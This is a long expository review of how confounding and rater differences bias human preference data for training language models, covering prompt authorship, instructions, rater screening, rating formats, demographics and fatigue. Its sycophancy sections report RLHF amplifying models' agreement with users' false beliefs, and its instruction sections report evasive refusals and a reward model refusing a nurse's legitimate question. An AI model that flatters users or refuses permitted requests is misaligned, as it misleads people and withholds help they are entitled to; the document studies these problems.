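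A study with fixed prompts gives cleaner evidence that tastes differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from the same 60 and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had designed two of the answers to express opposing values, such as tradition and secular reason, and a third to balance them. Participants in every country differed widely in the values they favoured. Because they were randomly assigned prompts they had not written, differences in exposure cannot explain the spread. In the terms used here, whatever explains these differences in taste is an effect modifier.

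Random prompts do not guarantee that raters see the features they disagree about. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets of four answers contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security over self-expression. A rater's preference for such answers could not show up in the labels for those sets, whoever wrote the prompts.

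### How a tilt towards agreement grows

Self-written prompts may also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem from the labels through the reward model to the trained language model's behaviour.

Take a prompt $x$ that conveys a false belief. Some responses endorse the belief and others correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can push the scores of the two groups apart, so Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over such pairs:

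$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, endorsing responses get a higher average score if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. If the fit is imperfect, a large enough $B(x)$ still guarantees a higher score. Winning most comparisons does not guarantee one, because $B(x)$ averages log-odds rather than win rates. For example, if endorsing responses have a 60% chance of winning in 90% of pairs and a 1% chance in the other 10%, they win 54% of all comparisons, but $B(x)$ is about –0.09.

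Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. In the idealised version, the trained model gives response $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. If every endorsing response scores $\Delta$ higher than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. A modest tilt in the labels can therefore become a strong habit. A model that never endorsed the false belief in the first place would not start to, since there would be nothing to multiply.

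Shapira and colleagues looked for this tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each. The correcting responses scored higher on average on most prompts, but the endorsing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more responses to choose from, the selected response was more often sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and less often sycophantic on the others.

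### Why authorship might matter

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour responses that endorse a user's belief. Raters may like a supportive answer even when they do not share the belief, or they may favour answers that match their own beliefs. Who wrote the prompt matters only for the second reason. If that reason holds, raters should favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are then likely to hold the belief it expresses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels from prompt authors produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, but they did not test this.

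An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 20% of people hold a false belief. These believers choose a response that endorses it over one that corrects it 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. Only believers write prompts that express the belief. Before training, the language model endorses it in 30% of its responses.

| | Prompt's author judges | Random rater judges |
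|---|---|---|
| Endorsing response wins | 70% | 38% |
| Score gap in favour of endorsing | 0.85 | –0.49 |
| Endorsement after training with $\beta=1$ | 50% | 21% |
| Endorsement after training with $\beta=3$ | 84% | 9% |

People in this example prefer responses that match their own views, whoever is asking, and not because they like flattery. But if those who hold the correct belief also write prompts and judge the responses, the response that agrees with the user wins on their prompts too. The reward model then learns to agree with the user on both groups' prompts, which is the same kind of false rule as the one about technical questions and detail. Independent raters would remove this part of the bias, but not a preference for supportive answers as such.

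Whether the rule is an error again depends on whether the developer wants to satisfy the people who ask or to learn what people in general prefer.

### Evidence for and against the conjecture

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test when they compared three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey.

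Arena's users write their own prompts. HH-RLHF's raters appear to have done the same: *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers were asked to hold open-ended conversations and choose between responses as they went. (Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these raters as choosing "as if" they had written the requests, which fits badly with that account.) In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of prompts and responses, so most of these judges cannot have written the prompts. The larger gaps therefore appear where people judge responses to their own prompts, as the conjecture predicts.

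Part of the contrast comes from ties, which are pairs with two equally agreeable responses. Ties made up 70% of pairs in Community Alignment, 40% in HH-RLHF and 52% in Arena. Excluding them shrinks the difference but does not remove it, since the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Language does not explain the contrast, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points.

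The details fit the conjecture less well. It concerns false beliefs, but the two datasets with self-written prompts, HH-RLHF and Arena, differ greatly on them. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and –2.3 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims by users who seemed open to correction, the gap was negative in Arena (–3.5) and positive in Community Alignment (4.1). The datasets also differ in their raters, subjects and instructions, and in how the models produced the responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the prompts.

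*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) offers weak evidence against a large effect of authorship. Some participants considered hypothetical conflicts, and others discussed a conflict of their own with an AI model. Both groups rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher. If participants preferred these responses mainly because the responses agreed with them, one might expect a larger difference for their own conflicts. But the study was not designed to compare the two groups, and people can easily take sides in a hypothetical conflict.

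People who choose their own topic like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave the most useful advice. No independent raters judged the same conversations, so this result is compatible with either of Shapira and colleagues' explanations.

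### What authors know that strangers do not

Using raters who did not write the prompts would break the link between raters' beliefs and the prompts, but these raters may not know what the prompt's author wanted. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of responses to their own queries, which may be about subjects that hired raters do not know. However, nobody checks whether users choose carefully.

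Evidence from a different task suggests that strangers can miss a lot about a writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that authors attributed to their own posts with the labels that human raters and language models gave those posts. Agreement with the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters from the same group as the author did only slightly better than those from other groups. Choosing between two answers to a factual question probably requires less insight into the author, but choosing between two answers to a request for personal advice may require as much.

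Language models also have trouble standing in for a prompt's author. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four of them as judges of research reports tailored to individual users. The models received the same background material as the users, including their papers, and predicted which parts of the reports the users would like or dislike. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

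Cai and Li would keep the authors as raters and filter out the careless ones. They show users responses from a stronger model A and a weaker model B, and assume that

$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average share of all people who would prefer A's response on this user's prompts, and $\eta$ runs from 0 for a user who clicks at random to 1 for a fully attentive one. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and equal for all users, which can be false when users write their own prompts. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.6 overall, but one fully attentive user asks easy questions that both models answer well, so their $\mu$ is only 0.52. This user picks A 52% of the time, and the formula with $\mu=0.6$ gives $\eta=0.2$. The filter would discard a careful rater because of the questions they asked, and the data would lose their labels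 on easy questions. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when this assumption fails.

### Instructions that set both the prompt and the criterion

When PRISM invited participants to discuss something controversial, they talked more often about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while their unguided conversations were more often about recipes or travel. But everyone received the same guidance, and most participants held equal numbers of each type of conversation, so the guidance did little to make different kinds of people write about different topics. Participants were also free to judge the answers by any standard they liked.

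Crowdworkers wrote prompts and compared responses for HH-RLHF under two sets of instructions. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues asked them to seek help or advice and pick the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, and training then treats the other response as better. The instruction is a confounder in the strict sense because it affects both the prompts and the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measure how closely prompt type and objective are linked by the probability that a prompt's type matches its author's objective. That probability is 1 in the original HH-RLHF data, so there is no overlap, and we cannot tell from the data alone how a rater with one objective would have judged the other type of prompt.

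Some requests could come from either group. Suppose both ask how much of a medicine is dangerous, and 90% of these questions come from people trying to provoke harm. If a refusal counts as the better response in 90% of their comparisons but only 10% of the helpfulness group's, it is preferred in 82% of comparisons overall. A reward model would learn to score refusals higher on this question, and a nurse with a good reason to ask would also get a refusal.

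The instruction also affected later turns, because the conversation continued from the chosen response. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve, while harmlessness conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise other developers to let raters move conversations in the better direction. A reward model trained on these data can infer from the earlier turns which standard the rater was probably using. The data also give it few examples of how a harmful conversation might recover, because each further turn began from the worse response.

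Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human feedback, often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) attributes this evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded it. For that paper's evaluations, Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. According to a figure caption, this instruction affected the harmlessness scores of the models trained on human feedback. The same response could therefore win or lose depending on the instruction, even if the raters' own opinions of evasiveness had not changed.

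Online communities can link prompts to standards without formal instructions. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes questions and replies from Reddit and uses votes to infer which of two replies people preferred. Each Reddit community has its own subject, rules and habits, so the labels reflect the standards of the people who read and vote there. Voters in a legal advice community may reward caution, for example, and voters in a cooking community may reward personal experience. A reward model trained on the pooled votes cannot distinguish legal questions that call for caution from voters who would favour caution on any subject. That would require comparing the same people's votes on both subjects, which is not possible because the votes are anonymous.

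### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI selected the raters for InstructGPT partly by how well their judgments agreed with its researchers' judgments. Coyne notes that checking raters against the designers' labels makes sense if the raters' job is to extend the designers' views to new cases. It makes much less sense if the raters are supposed to represent the public.

This kind of selection can change the result even if the developer later assigns every prompt at random. Suppose half of all applicants choose a cautious response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. The researchers always choose the cautious response and hire applicants who agree with them on at least 15 of 20 test pairs. About 80% of the first group pass, but only 0.2% of the second. The cautious response would win 60% of comparisons among all applicants and 80% among those hired.

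This is selection rather than confounding, since exposure need not depend on taste within the hired pool. The screening brings the labels closer to the researchers' own view, but the win rate is wrong by 20 points as an estimate for all applicants. Screening would also raise the chance that two raters make the same choice, from 52% for random applicants to 68% for hired raters. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that the labels reflect the public's preferences.

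### Wording

Small changes in an instruction can change the question that raters answer. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with asking what most people would find offensive and asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. A rater could answer all three differently for the same joke without contradicting themselves. If a developer changes both the wording and the prompts between batches, the wording becomes a confounder.

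Survey researchers have known for decades that different wordings of the same question can get different answers, but controlled trials of instructions for people who judge AI responses are hard to find. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested the effect of wording on language models that label texts. Restructuring the clauses of an instruction without changing its meaning moved the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3 points, which could have been chance. These results are a reason to test wording on human raters, but they don't show how large the effect would be, because people may be less sensitive than the models or sensitive to different changes.

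Other material on the screen also affects ratings. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that showing people rationales written by a language model changed how plausible they rated statements. An interface that shows such rationales only for difficult prompts would therefore lead annotators to judge responses to those prompts by a different standard.

### Ratings against rankings

The format of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two formats on 500 pairs of responses. One group of crowdworkers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, while the other saw both responses and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines about accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' judgments for each item and checked whether the ratings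 implied the same result as the direct comparison.

The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. Most of these differences were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners for 14% of all pairs, which is about one in three of the pairs with a winner in both formats.

Format may not be the only reason the ratings and comparisons disagreed. Thirteen workers did the ratings and another thirteen did the comparisons, so differences between the formats are confounded with differences between the groups. Workers also disagreed within a single format. In direct comparisons, a fourth worker matched the combined verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Two separate groups using the same format would therefore have disagreed on many pairs too, but the experiment did not measure how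 many.

A further check suggests the numerical scale is not the main problem. Bansal and colleagues collected 1-to-7 ratings again with both responses on the screen, and the results disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. They suggest people attend to different qualities when they see an alternative. Random error could also account for some of the disagreement.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. Human judges then evaluated the chosen responses against those of a reference model. When the judges made direct comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the judges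 gave ratings, that advantage disappeared, and the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

Explicit ratings can also differ from what people report in conversation. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users rated a chatbot directly and then answered interview questions, and a language model scored their answers. The direct ratings were much higher than the interview scores and only weakly correlated with them, though harsh scoring by the language model could explain part of the gap. A developer who merged direct ratings of one model with interview scores for another would therefore favour the first.

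## Rater identity and background

PRISM showed that people from different backgrounds ask chatbots about different things, so background confounds preference data if it also affects which answers people prefer. Raters differ, sometimes a great deal, but categories such as age, gender and education usually explain little of the difference. A developer who records only these categories can miss most of what sets raters apart.

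### Finding features that raters might disagree about

Researchers measuring differences in taste often choose features such as length or politeness in advance, so they cannot discover preferences they did not think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) extracts the features from the data instead. It covers seven datasets, including Arena, PRISM, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Reddit votes, and excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

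They used an embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to compress this difference into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. Only about four of the 32 may be nonzero for a typical pair, which pushes each number to represent one recognisable feature on which the responses differ. The number's sign shows which response has more of that feature.

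Next, Movva and colleagues gave a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and had it describe what set the responses apart, such as the use of emojis. They had another language model apply the description to 300 new pairs, and kept the feature only if the results correlated significantly with its values. The method used the raters' choices only in the last step, when a logistic regression estimated how each feature related to those choices, holding the difference in length constant.

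The features predicted choices fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect prediction scores 1. Some raters in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and about 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The method did worst on HH-RLHF, where the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so it can miss some of raters' tastes.

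### How much individual raters differ

Community Alignment records who gave each label, and many raters gave enough labels to study individually. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each rater and feature, then estimated how much the true slopes vary across raters, after allowing for the error in each estimate. The table lists the five features whose slopes vary most. Slopes are in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature, and the last column follows from the other two if slopes are normally distributed.

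| Feature | Average slope | Standard deviation across raters | Raters with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | –0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | –0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | –0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | –0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

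Raters disagreed most about format, by a wide margin. Prose was the least popular feature in the dataset and beat a list in only about a quarter of the pairs where the formats differed, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer it. If one response has a standard deviation more prose than the other, an average rater chooses it 41% of the time. The figure is 51% for a rater whose slope is one standard deviation above the average and 31% for a rater whose slope is one standard deviation below. Raters differed little on features such as outdoor activities or food, where slopes had a standard deviation of only 0.07.

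The ranking of features held up when Movva and colleagues split the raters in half and repeated the analysis. That check used raters with at least 200 labels each, so it shows little about occasional raters.

Some of the variation may come from what raters asked about, since they were told to start conversations themselves. Someone who often asks for travel itineraries may choose lists because lists suit itineraries. That person would get a different slope from someone who asks about grief, even if both would make the same choices on the same prompts.

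Knowing a rater's preferred format improved predictions slightly, raising AUC by up to 1.1%. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of a rater's conversations to estimate a personal slope for prose, then predicted the rest of that rater's choices. Only 16% of pairs differed on this feature, which limits how much one slope can add.

### What a group average says about a person

Movva and colleagues also tested whether slopes differ between demographic groups. The preference for prose varied with age, education and gender. Reactions to sustainability varied with country and politics, and reactions to cultural or spiritual reflections varied with education and politics. Slopes differed significantly for 17 pairs of a feature and a demographic category, after correction for the number of features.

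These results are only p-values, so they don't show whether older raters like prose more or less than younger ones, or by how much. The regressions include a term for the group but none for the individual rater. If a few prolific members of an age group love prose, each of their labels counts as independent evidence about the whole group. P-values that accounted for this would probably be larger.

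Even a well-established group difference can be of little use for predicting an individual's preferences. Suppose that raters fall into two equally large age groups, with average slopes for prose of –0.27 among younger raters and –0.47 among older ones, and that the standard deviation across all raters is still 0.42. Younger raters are then twice as likely to prefer prose (25% versus 12%), but age explains only 6% of the variation in slopes. A randomly chosen younger rater likes prose more than a randomly chosen older one 64% of the time, compared with 50% if age made no difference. The best guess for anyone in either group is still that they prefer lists.

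The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict how individual raters label toxic comments. It added layers for demographic groups to a neural network that already modelled individual raters, but predictions did not improve significantly.

### Preferences that change sign between datasets

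Differences between whole datasets are larger and easier to misread. Movva and colleagues compared 12 features across five datasets, using a language model to judge which response in each pair showed more of each feature. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. Arena's users strongly favoured an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature.

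These datasets may attract people with different tastes, but a feature's effect on preference can also change sign because the mix of prompts differs, even if the people are identical. Suppose everyone chooses the response with a joke 60% of the time on casual prompts and 20% of the time on serious ones. Jokes then win 56% of comparisons in a dataset with 90% casual prompts and 24% in one with 10% casual prompts.

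The value of a response's content seems to depend on the prompt. When Movva and colleagues allowed for this in the 2026 version of their paper, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This coefficient is misleading, because the examples suggest that raters may have disliked the mentions for being irrelevant, not out of hostility to the environment. For instance, one person asked how to build a website and received a response about choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy. A reward model could wrongly apply the same penalty to questions where sustainability matters.

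Instructions differ between datasets too. In HH-RLHF, responses that helped with violent or illegal requests did worse than refusals, while on Arena refusals lowered the win rate by 31 points. But for HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels, annotators were told to pick the more harmful response, so the difference from Arena reflects the instructions as well as the annotators.

The way developers generate responses also affects which preferences appear in the data, even when raters receive the same instruction. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, which often differed in whether they engaged with a controversial question at all. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content. A preference for answers that engage with the question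 would show up mainly in PRISM, whoever the raters were.

Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure whether their features causally affect preferences. A feature may only correlate with what the raters cared about, and a reward model can still learn it. If a feature's association with preference changes sign between two groups of raters, a researcher can attribute the change to the raters only if both groups saw the same prompts and responses under the same instructions.

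A developer may also decide that some recorded preferences should not count. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which users had most clearly voted against a refusal, often in favour of toxic content. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% without reducing its general performance. Guessing would score 25% on the test. Reversing the labels makes them a less accurate record of what Arena's users chose, so it makes sense only if those users are not the target population on questions of safety.

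### Two very different estimates of rater variance

Estimates of how much raters differ range from large to almost zero. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English and psychology compare 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length, and the other from a model without that training. The students chose a winner on each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. Three match-ups between models and six questions gave 18 sets of votes, and variance between raters exceeded variance between pairs in 12 of them.

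The earlier study of statistical code, *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, had nine raters and found almost no variance between them.

| | Story comparisons | Statistical code |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Which of two stories is better | Score from 0 to 5 on a set criterion |
| Meaning of the rater term | Leaning towards one of the two models | Leniency |
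| Rater variance | 0.38 (median, in log-odds) | 0.0014 (in points) |
| Other estimated variance | 0.28 between pairs (median) | 2.80 left over |
| Rater share of the total | About 10% | 0.05% |

The variances are in different units, so only the shares in the last row are roughly comparable. A logistic model has a built-in error variance of about 3.29, which is included in the calculation of the 10%.

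The two rater terms measure different things. When a student compares two stories, the student's leniency cancels out, leaving their leaning towards one model, which is called a rater slope here. The code study estimated only rater intercepts. If one rater had favoured GPT-4.0 and another Llama, but both gave the same average score, their disagreement would have ended up in the residual variance.

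*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the variance in ratings more fully, into four sources: real differences between the things rated, differences in raters' general severity, disagreements about particular items, and random error. The code study's leftover variance of 2.80 combines at least three of these. It includes large differences in quality, because some programs ran perfectly and others failed completely. Comparing the variance between raters, 0.0014, with 2.80 therefore understates the raters' influence, although a standard deviation of 0.04 points is still tiny.

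The design of the code study also encouraged agreement. Raters were statisticians who had trained on the criteria. Some had correct reference code, and others had the log showing whether the program ran. Code that ran without errors automatically received full marks for execution. Quality controllers then reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies, which could have removed some differences between raters before the analysis. Each group of three raters scored different criteria, and the analysis gave every criterion its own average, so if one group had been stricter, its criteria would have looked harder to meet.

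Judging fiction leaves much more room for taste. The students weighed the five qualities differently, and some relied more on engagement and authenticity than others did. They probably weren't clicking at random, because for six of the seven, the overall choice agreed well with at least one quality. The stories were also about equally good. In an earlier study that used the same five qualities, the stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak models, and the average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean no noise from raters. For the new stories, it was about 0.27. When stories hardly differ in quality, differences between readers account for more of the result.

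The question raters are asked affects how much they agree, even when the raters and the texts stay the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were. The correlation between raters was 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. A developer therefore can't apply an estimate of rater variance from one task to a different task.

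### Results that depend on who was in the room

Ignoring rater variance can make a result look far more certain than it is. In the story study, GPT-5 won 60% of overall votes against GPT-4o in one setting and 63% in another. When the researchers repeatedly sampled pairs at random from their data, with repeats allowed, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of the samples. But once they also modelled rater variance, the 95% interval around the 60% ran from 43% to 78%, so the preference was no longer significant.

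Each of those random draws contained votes from the same seven students, so the draws showed how the result might change with other stories but not with other readers. Across all match-ups, one student chose the reasoning model 37% of the time and another chose it 80%. For GPT-5 in the first setting, the estimated rater variance was 0.49. If a typical reader picks GPT-5 in 60% of pairs, a reader one standard deviation above would pick it in 75%, and a reader one standard deviation below would pick it in 43%. Seven people drawn from such a population could easily pick GPT-5 in fewer than half of pairs overall.

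Removing any single student moved the overall result by at most 4.1 points, so the result did not depend on any one student. However, seven new students could still differ from these seven.

The same thing happened with ratings in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), where three raters scored the outputs of eight systems on the same 290 items. An F-ratio here divides the variation between systems by another source of variation, and values near 1 are unremarkable. The ratio was 18.62 when the divisor was the leftover noise, but 0.59 when it was how much the raters disagreed about the systems. The data therefore could not establish which system people in general would rate highest, though with only three raters, the systems may still have differed in quality.

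Neither case involves confounding, since all raters judged the same material. Their tastes affected how far the result would apply to other people.

### How well demographics predict labels

Most research on demographics and labels concerns offensive or toxic language, where background probably matters more than in ordinary chatbot comparisons. *Who and What?* summarises the early findings. Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that more conservative raters rated anti-Black statements as less toxic but texts in African American English as more toxic. Pei and Jurgens found in 2023 that gender and age affected labels in POPQUORN, a dataset that includes offensiveness ratings for Reddit comments. But *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) notes that many such studies do not measure how much of the variation background explains.

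*Who and What?* reanalyses POPQUORN with a separate baseline for each rater, which Pei and Jurgens had not used. No demographic category on its own then had a clear effect, either in POPQUORN or in a second dataset, on hate speech. The baselines matter because the 262 POPQUORN raters labelled about 50 comments each. Without them, 50 labels from one severe older rater look like evidence from 50 older people. But the method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so weak demographic effects may still exist.

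Some combinations of background and content affected scores. In POPQUORN, older raters' scores depended more than younger raters' on whether a comment contained hateful words. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower scores than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals. Comparing all older raters with all younger ones would partly cancel out these differences.

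The raters of a third dataset were randomly split into two demographically similar halves to see whether such effects are stable. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, an association between Egyptian raters and abusive words appeared in only one.

Hindu raters seemed to give lower hate scores to texts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters, but this difference probably came from which raters judged which texts. By coincidence, more Hindu raters had judged these texts, and they tended to label them as not hateful. The data are not enough to tell whether the raters were more tolerant or the texts were milder.

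Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained and tested language models to predict individual raters' labels, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters across five tasks. The tasks included offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN and safety ratings of conversations with AI from DICES-350, in which 104 raters each judged most of the same 350 conversations. The models had the same kind of architecture as reward models. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number.

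When the model had seen a rater's other labels in training, demographics improved its predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For new raters, demographics brought negligible gains over the text alone. Most of the improvement from demographics for the familiar raters came from those with a unique combination of attributes. If a pool contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile works as an identification number, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

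Richer background data can explain more of the variance in ratings. In *iNews* (2025), participants rated how strongly news posts affected them emotionally. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variance in these ratings. Adding a broad set of variables about the participants raised this to 28.6%, while using each participant's identity raised it to 31.7%. The background variables captured more than four fifths of what identity added. This is the best evidence here for recording background, but part of the gain may have the same explanation as the gains in *Beyond Demographics*, because fewer people share a profile that contains more variables.

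In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each described situation, giving about 23,000 judgments in total. Raters in every recorded demographic group chose actions that showed the trait under study at similar rates. This is evidence against a broad demographic effect, but opposite differences on individual traits could cancel out in an average over many traits, for example if one group favoured caution and another favoured directness.

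### Whether to adjust for demographics

Adjusting for demographics can be useful even when they predict individual taste poorly, because a category that explains little of the variation can still bias a result if it is closely tied to exposure. In the invented example, the average slope for prose is –0.27 among younger raters and –0.47 among older ones. If younger raters supply 90% of the labels on travel and older raters supply 90% of those on technology, the slopes will appear to be about –0.29 for travel and –0.45 for technology. Topic then appears to change the taste for prose by 0.16, although it has no effect within either group. Analysing the groups separately removes this error, even though age explains only 6% of the differences between people.

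Demographic records also show whom the labels represent. A developer who wants labels that represent a country's adults needs to know whether the rater pool resembles them. *Who and What?* points out that checking the pool as a whole isn't enough, because a representative dataset can still contain many items judged only by members of the majority group.

The main argument against relying on demographics is that tastes may differ mostly within demographic groups. If raters who love prose, whatever their age, write most of the travel prompts, adjusting for age won't remove the resulting bias. Finer categories would capture more of the differences but leave fewer raters in each, so a few unusual people could be mistaken for typical members of their group. Adjusting for an anonymous rater ID accounts for everything stable about a rater without asking about race or religion. But this helps only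 if each rater has judged enough varied material to reveal their tastes, and researchers can't use it to tell whether the pool resembles the target population.

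## Fatigue, drift and unstable judgments

Adjusting for a rater's ID controls for that rater's stable traits, but raters also tire, learn the task, speed up and shift their standards as they work. The same rater may therefore choose differently in the first hour and the fifth. If the pairs they see in those hours also differ, time on task confounds the data.

### How a change within one rater becomes a confounder

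Many projects accidentally link when raters judge an item to what kind of item it is. A vendor may start raters on easy tasks, or put all the coding prompts in one batch. When data arrive in weekly batches, later judgments may also be about newer models.

Suppose a rater picks the longer response 65% of the time when fresh and 45% when tired, regardless of the prompt. If the rater sees 80% of everyday prompts early in the session, while fresh, and 80% of coding prompts late, while tired, the longer response wins 61% of the everyday comparisons and 49% of the coding ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to favor length for everyday prompts but not for coding, even though the type of prompt never affected the rater's choices. Adjusting for the rater's ID doesn't help, because the ID stays the same as the rater tires.

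Fatigue can distort a comparison between models even if it only adds random clicks. Say an older model truly beats a reference model 70% of the time and a newer model beats the same reference 75% of the time. A rater judges the older model while fresh and the newer one while tired, when 40% of their clicks are random. The newer model's recorded win rate is then $0.6 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 50 = 65\%$, which is lower than the older model's 70% even though the newer model is better.

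When a rater's leniency drifts, the change cancels out of comparisons, just as differences in leniency between raters do, but it distorts ratings given at different times.

Labels can improve over time as well as get worse. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite crowdsourcing studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per label fell quickly and then levelled off. In their own data, from 44 students, labels on easy tweets were more reliable than labels on difficult ones, but only after the students had had some practice. Early and late labels can therefore differ because of practice, tiredness or the items themselves.

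### The parole-board dispute

The best-known claim about fatigue and judgment comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. They analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose working day was divided into three sessions by food breaks. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The study became a standard example of how tired or hungry people fall back on the easy decision, which here was to refuse.

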